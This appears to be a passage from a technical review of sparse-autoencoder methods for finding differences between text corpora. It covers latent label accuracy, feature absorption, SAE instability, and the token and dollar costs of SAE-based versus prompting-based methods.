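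Some latents may have no good label. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random latents from the roughly 262,000 in an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, even the texts that activated the latent most strongly had no clear pattern in common. The public label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

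The SAE method probably does better than this, because it selects latents with large gaps and writes new labels for them. But when a latent's examples have nothing in common, a new label doesn't help, and a labelling model will usually produce a plausible phrase anyway.

### Testing labels against a judge

Jiang and colleagues measured how well labels predict which documents activate a latent. A judge read every document and decided whether the label was true of it, and the team compared these verdicts with the latent's activity. Precision is the share of active documents that have the property according to the judge. Recall is the share of documents with the property in which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

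F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a latent is active in 200 documents, the judge finds the property in 300, and 150 documents are in both groups. Precision is 75% (150 of 200), recall is 50% (150 of 300) and F1 is 0.6. A label that is too broad lowers recall, and one that is too narrow lowers precision.

The test compared SAEs for two reader models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 100 random latents per dataset. The three datasets had 1,000 texts each: texts from the Pile, biology paper abstracts, and GPT-5's replies to chat prompts. With new labels, the larger reader had a clearly higher median F1 on the GPT-5 replies, which resemble the conversations used to train both SAEs. The readers did about equally well on the other two datasets. With the stored labels, each reader's scores were similar across the three datasets, though the smaller reader's varied more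 from latent to latent.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that latents are fairly robust to a change of domain, and that raising F1 will require better SAEs rather than larger readers. But similar scores across datasets don't show that the labels are accurate, since labels could be equally poor everywhere. F1 also depends on how common a property is. If a latent is active in half of the documents and its label is true of an unrelated half, F1 is still 0.5. The test included only latents active in more than 10% of documents, so it provides no evidence about rarer ones.

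An imperfect label doesn't have to ruin a comparison. Let r be the recall and e the false alarm rate, which is the share of documents without the property in which the latent is active anyway. If both are the same in the two corpora, the firing-rate gap is

g = (r − e) × V

where V is the difference according to the judge. With r = 0.6 and e = 0.1, a difference of 20 percentage points produces a gap of 10 points in the same direction. The trouble starts when the errors differ between corpora. If 40% of the documents in both corpora have the property, but recall is 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, the latent has a gap of 12 points and there is no difference behind it.

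### When a latent falls silent

A latent's recall can differ between corpora because of feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe in *A is for Absorption*. They studied latents that detect a word's first letter, since the right answer is known for every word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. But on "short", it is inactive, and latent 1085, which detects that word, is active instead.

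To reconstruct the activation on "short", the SAE needs to represent both the word and the fact that it starts with S. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to latent 1085 and leave latent 6510 at zero. One active latent then reconstructs the activation as well as two would, with a lower sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by removing that direction from latent 1085, after which the latent no longer had a significant effect on whether the model could name the first letter.

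They also reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate if the specific feature was present. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

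Absorption can hide a difference between corpora. Suppose 30% of the documents in A mention a dog, compared with 20% in B. The ones in B all use the word "dog", but a third of the ones in A name only a breed, spread evenly over ten breeds. If each breed has a latent that absorbs the general dog feature, the dog latent doesn't fire on the documents that name only a breed, so it fires in 20% of both corpora. Each breed latent has a gap of only 0.01, below the cutoff of 0.03. The SAE method then misses a difference of ten percentage points, and the judge can't correct this because it never receives a hypothesis about dogs.

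Absorption can reverse a gap. If half of A's dog documents mention only terriers, the dog latent fires in 15% of A and 20% of B, even though A has more dog documents. A judge would catch this error by finding more dog documents in A. The effect is probably weaker in whole documents than on single words, because a text about a terrier often also uses the word "dog", and one active token is enough for the latent to count as firing in the document. Jiang and colleagues list absorption among their method's limitations but don't measure how much it affects firing rates.

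### SAEs with random parts

Labels can be convincing even when much of an SAE is random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. In a third version, the decoder's directions could move only a little from their random starting points. These partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones, getting 0.87 rather than 0.90 on a test of the latents' interpretability and 0.69 rather than 0.72 on a test of how well single latents match known concepts.

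A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a concept the reader model uses. This matters less for comparing corpora, where a latent only has to respond to some recognisable property of the text. Even a partly random SAE is applied to the activations of a trained language model, which contain a lot of information about the text. A useful test would be to run the SAE method with a partly random SAE and see whether the judge confirms equally large differences. If it does, the method's success would be due more to the reader model than to the trained dictionary.

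More worryingly, the same paper shows that SAEs can miss most features, especially rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, yet accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. As far as Jiang and colleagues know, the Goodfire SAE uses BatchTopK, one of the three weaker designs. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial ones, but the result is a reason not to treat the lack of a latent for a rare property as evidence that the corpora don't differ in it.

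### Would a retrained SAE have the same latents?

SAE training starts from random values, so a second run on the same data can produce a different dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs for GPT-2 that differed only in these starting values. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

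Latents that rarely reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. But together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Each SAE seems to divide this region differently.

Unstable latents still fire often enough to affect a comparison. If an unstable latent is active on 0.18% of tokens, and each token is independent of the others, it would fire in about 59% of 500-token documents. A second SAE might therefore detect the same difference in wording but split it between other latents, some with gaps below the cutoff.

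The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million, using a stricter test that pairs latents one to one and compares both their encoder and decoder directions. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The reconstructions were already close to those of the fully trained SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same latents.

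In a corpus comparison, this mostly affects which hypotheses come up. Two teams using different SAEs could get different lists of hypotheses from the same texts, and all of them could be true. Finding the same difference with a second SAE is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one training run, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that a latent's reappearance doesn't show that its label is right.

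### Checking a description

The easiest check is to read examples of text that activates the latent. They should come from both corpora, because a latent may respond to offers of help in A and to the word "know" in B. They should also include weak activations as well as strong ones, since the SAE method counts them equally. Another check is to read documents that should have the property according to the label but don't activate the latent. If many of them do have it, the label may be too broad, or another latent may have absorbed some of the cases.

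Relabelling the latent using examples from the corpora being compared removes errors that come from labelling it on a different kind of text. Relabelling it twice, with different examples each time, shows how much the label depends on the sample. If one label mentions offers of help and the other mentions the phrase "let me know", the examples don't show which is right.

A judge can then test the label on held-out documents. It helps to calculate recall and the false alarm rate separately for each corpus, because a difference in either rate can create or hide a gap between the corpora. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the support for a label weak if it consists only of selected examples where the latent is active. They consider it moderate if the label also predicts the latent's activity on new texts, and stronger if the label stays accurate on difficult cases that seem to have the property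 but don't.

The most informative check is to edit the text and run the reader again. For latent 101, one could take a reply, change only its last sentence and see which of the two explanations fits:

| Last sentence | If the latent detects "let me know" | If it detects offers of help |
|---|---|---|
| Let me know if you'd like more detail. | Active | Active |
| Want a shorter version? | Silent | Active |
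| She let me know that she was late. | Active | Silent |

A language model can make such edits to hundreds of replies, but a person should check a sample, because a paraphrase can remove the property along with the wording. The judge should also assess the edited replies. If it finds an offer of help in "She let me know that she was late", its verdicts on the original replies may also be wrong.

The same approach works for a whole corpus. One could replace "let me know" with other wording in every reply from both chatbots and count again. If the gap falls from 0.34 to 0.02, the phrase accounts for nearly all of it, and the hypothesis should be that A uses this phrase more often. The judge would then have to assess separately whether A also offers more help.

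## What does each method cost?

Jiang and colleagues report that prompting uses two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method to generate hypotheses. Both methods cost little at current prices, but checking the hypotheses can cost far more than generating them.

### Token counts

These counts cover everything up to the finished hypotheses, including new labels for the latents, but exclude the judge. The numbers in brackets are multiples of the SAE method's count.

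| Comparison | SAE method | LLM-S (summaries) | LLM-C (clusters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots, each against nine others | 3.5M | 25.3M (7.2) | 27.5M (7.9) |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 0.7M | 1.7M (2.4) | 1.3M (1.9) |
| Gemini with an evaluation or deployment notice against Gemini without one | 7.4M | 15.4M (2.1) | 13.3M (1.8) |

The August 2025 version of the work reports 3.3 million tokens for the prompting baseline on LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, almost twice the later figure for LLM-S. Both versions report 700,000 tokens for the SAE method, so the ratio of baseline tokens to SAE tokens fell from 4.7 to 2.4 only because the baseline figure fell.

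For the ten chatbots, LLM-S may use less than seven times as many tokens as the SAE method. The reader model accounts for 2.4 million of the SAE method's 3.5 million tokens, which is only 240 per reply if it processed all 10,000 replies. LLM-S used about 8,400 tokens per prompt in each of the three comparisons. On LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, about 1,400 tokens per prompt went to things other than the replies, such as instructions and notes. With the same overhead here, the ten replies to a prompt would average about 700 tokens each. The reader would then need 7 million tokens, and LLM-S would use about three times as many tokens as the SAE method.

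The reader's count may cover only the three target chatbots, since 3,000 replies of 800 tokens make 2.4 million tokens. Or Gemini may have written much longer notes when it had ten replies to compare, which would be a real cost of prompting.

### Reading once or many times

The SAE method saves the most processing when the same corpora appear in several comparisons. The reader processes each document once, and a script stores whether each of the 65,536 latents was active, which takes 8 kilobytes per document at one bit per latent. Later comparisons reuse these values, while LLM-S and LLM-C have to process the documents again.

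Suppose a user has k corpora of T tokens each and compares every pair. The number of pairs is P = k(k − 1)/2, and the token counts are

SAE method = kT + PL

Prompting = P(2T + D)

L is the number of tokens used to label and merge latents in one comparison. D is the number of non-document tokens a prompting method processes in one comparison, such as those in instructions, notes and summaries. A prompting method processes each document k − 1 times, or nine times for ten corpora.

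The values of T, L and D below come from Jiang and colleagues' counts. The chat corpora have 1,000 replies of about 170 tokens, and the coding corpora have 2,000 replies of about 1,050 tokens.

| Corpora | SAE method | LLM-S | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chat corpora | 0.7M | 1.7M | 2.4 |
| 10 chat corpora | 17.9M | 76.5M | 4.3 |
| 2 coding corpora | 4.8M | 7.7M | 1.6 |
| 10 coding corpora | 45.8M | 346.5M | 7.6 |

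Reuse helps more with the coding corpora because reading makes up more of their cost. The advantage levels off as the number of corpora grows because every pair needs its own labels. For the chat corpora, the advantage approaches a limit of 4.7x. Using the stored labels would raise this limit but make the descriptions less accurate.

Users can also reuse the output of prompting if the model describes each document separately. For example, they could store the feature lists that the method in *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* produces and count features from those lists in every later comparison.

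### Prices in December 2026

Token prices vary by model and provider. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, lists the reader model at $0.10 per million input tokens on its page *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*. Other providers charge up to $0.60, according to LLM Reference's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (free) on OpenRouter*. Google Cloud charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer relative of the model that Jiang and colleagues used for labelling. Both Gemini prices double in January 2027.

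The published token counts don't separate Gemini's input from its output. If every Gemini token costs as much as an input token, the comparison of LLaVA-Next and Vicuna costs:

SAE method: 0.34M × $0.10 + 0.36M × $0.75 = $0.30

LLM-S: 1.7M × $0.75 = $1.28

LLM-S is therefore 4.2 times as expensive, although it uses 2.4 times as many tokens. If the reader costs $0.60 per million tokens, the SAE method costs $0.47, and LLM-S is 2.7 times as expensive. Public LLM API Prices' *gemini-2.5-flash* gives a March 2026 input price of $0.30 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. With that model, the SAE method would cost $0.14 and LLM-S would cost $0.51.

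The actual costs are higher because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. This probably affects LLM-S more, since Gemini writes notes on all 1,000 pairs of replies for that method, but only a short description of each of up to 200 latents for the SAE method.

The reader model's price is only a rough guide, because ordinary text services return text, not the activations that the SAE needs. On the user's own hardware, the reader needs less compute than in normal use, because it generates no text and can stop after layer 50 of Llama's 80 layers. Processing the prompts too, as Kempf and colleagues do, would add about two cents if they average 100 tokens.

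Putting all 340,000 tokens of replies from LLaVA-Next and Vicuna in a single Gemini prompt would cost about $0.26, less than either method. About 80% of the tokens LLM-S uses are overhead rather than replies, and much of the SAE method's saving comes from avoiding them. It is unknown whether a single prompt would find equally good differences.

### Checking can cost more than finding

Testing ten hypotheses on 2,000 replies requires 20,000 verdicts, whichever method proposed the hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues use a judge that checks one hypothesis against one reply per call and writes three to five sentences of reasoning before its answer. If each call takes 500 input tokens and 120 output tokens, the total is 10 million input tokens and 2.4 million output tokens, which cost $16.50 at the December prices.

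Including judging, the SAE method costs $16.80 and LLM-S costs $17.78, about 6% more. Judging takes even more calls with ten chatbots, because ten hypotheses about one target require 100,000 verdicts.

Kempf and colleagues give their judge both replies to a prompt and up to ten hypotheses at once, so it needs 1,000 calls instead of 20,000. At roughly 1,400 input tokens and 80 output tokens per call, those calls would cost $1.35. The totals would then be $1.65 for the SAE method and $2.63 for LLM-S, and the cost of finding hypotheses would matter again.

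However, this judge gives no reasoning, and its verdict on one hypothesis could influence its verdict on the next. It also picks which reply fits a hypothesis better, so its verdicts don't show how often each chatbot's replies have the property.

A user can also judge in stages. The judge could first check all ten hypotheses on 200 replies and drop those that show no sign of a difference. If five remain, checking them on the other 1,800 replies brings the total to 11,000 verdicts. However, a rare but real difference might not show up in the first 200 replies.

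### Training, labels and hardware

Jiang and colleagues used an existing SAE that came with labels. Anyone who needs a new one, for medical records or a language that existing SAEs cover poorly, has to train it first.

Training a small SAE takes little compute. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one training run on 5 to 50 million activations took less than an hour on a single GPU. An SAE for a 70-billion-parameter reader takes much more compute, partly because the reader has to process all the training text to produce the activations. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* estimates that properly testing a single change to an SAE's design can easily cost over $1,000 in computing, because the scores are noisy and each version needs several runs.

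A new SAE also needs labels, unless the user wants to relabel latents in every comparison. The research group EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labels for a million latents would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini or $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, labels for 65,536 latents would cost about $10 or $220. Testing the labels costs extra, but the user pays for this only once per SAE.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for most users. At the usual precision, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes and the first 50 layers take up almost 90, so neither fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Goodfire no longer offers the service that Jiang and colleagues used, so a user has to rent or own several processors and set up the software. Prompting requires only an account with a model provider. For a single comparison, a day of an engineer's time would cost more than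 all the token bills above.

### Ways to spend less

In the comparison of LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, labelling and merging account for $0.27 of the SAE method's $0.30 cost. Labelling fewer latents therefore saves more than using a smaller reader, but it could miss real differences.

The main advantage of a smaller reader is simpler hardware. Gemma 2 2B needs only about 5 gigabytes, but it recovered known differences less well than Llama, even with a dictionary of about the same size. Among small readers, dictionary size may matter more than model size. Jiang and colleagues tested Gemma SAEs on searching texts for a property. With dictionaries of 16,000 latents, readers with 2 and 9 billion parameters did about equally well, and larger dictionaries improved the results more than larger readers did. The larger dictionary also did better in the film and tone tests, so a large dictionary is the better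 choice for someone who has to use a small reader.

HypotheSAEs avoids the large reader by applying its SAE to one inexpensive embedding per document. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), it can analyse 200,000 Yelp reviews for about $1 in 20 minutes. The paper compares it with two prompting-based methods, NLParam and HypoGeniC, which would each require over $500 and 78 hours because a language model has to check hypotheses against every review to choose between them.

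To keep the test affordable, the team capped both rivals at 20,000 reviews and 50 times HypotheSAEs' budget. On new reviews, 15 of HypotheSAEs' 20 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with 11 and 12 out of 20 for the rivals. HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted the star ratings slightly better, but some, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restated the rating. The 500-fold cost gap doesn't apply to LLM-S, which reads each pair of replies once and counts nothing.

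Google halves the input price for prompts that can wait and run as a batch. It also charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has already processed and stored, plus a storage fee. Someone who asks ten questions about the same 340,000 tokens would pay about $0.48 for input instead of $2.55, plus $0.17 per hour of storage. The discount for stored input weakens the argument from reuse, but only when the repeated text is identical and comes at the start of the prompt.

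Using a smaller sample of prompts saves tokens for both methods, but it saves more for prompting. With 250 prompts instead of 1,000, LLM-S would use about 0.43 million tokens on LLaVA-Next and Vicuna. The SAE method would use about 0.45 million, because it still has to label up to 200 latents, so it would lose its advantage in tokens. The smaller sample would also double the standard error of every gap, from 0.022 to 0.045 for a latent that fires in half of the replies, so neither method could reliably find small differences.

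### Comparing a million images

The best evidence on very large collections comes from work on images. *LatentDiff* runs each image through CLIP, a model that represents images and words in the same space, and applies an SAE to the result. It names a latent with the closest of 20,000 common English words, so labelling requires no language model.

The team compared LatentDiff with VisDiff, a prompting method that captions sampled images and has a language model propose differences. In each of 90 tests, the two sets of photos shared a subject, such as dogs, but differed in what else appeared in some of them, such as surfboards or motorcycles. On equivalent hardware, LatentDiff took 0.96 hours in total and VisDiff took 5.4 hours. LatentDiff was also more accurate, averaging 0.55 in similarity to the right answer, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff.

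LatentDiff can also use a language model sparingly. It trains a small classifier, usually in under 15 seconds, to estimate the density ratio

r(h) = p_A(h) / p_B(h)

This is how much more common an image with representation h is in set A than in set B. A captioning model then describes only the ten most typical images from each set, and GPT-5-mini summarises how the captions differ. Replacing two of the SAE's five answers with answers from this procedure raised the average similarity from 0.55 to 0.68. The classifier can also help find differences that the SAE has no suitable latent for.

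In the largest test, the team split over a million images in half and removed a different category from each half. Processing the images took about ten hours on one H100 processor, and each comparison then took a few minutes. The average similarity was 0.41. Some answers were close but not exact, such as "builder" for buildings and "armor" for protective coverings.

These times don't apply directly to text because CLIP is far smaller than a 70-billion-parameter reader and produces one representation per image, while the reader produces one activation per token. At the December prices, reading a million 170-token chat replies with Llama would cost about $17, while running LLM-S on 500,000 pairs would cost about $640.

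A user can find a common difference without processing a million documents. LatentDiff's accuracy hardly changed between 200,000 and a million images, and the removed categories made up 1% to 5% of a half, so a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 10 to 50 examples. Reading everything is more useful for a property found in one document in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 would probably miss it, while a corpus of 500,000 would contain about 50 examples. To find such a property, the SAE method would also have to stop discarding gaps below 0.03.
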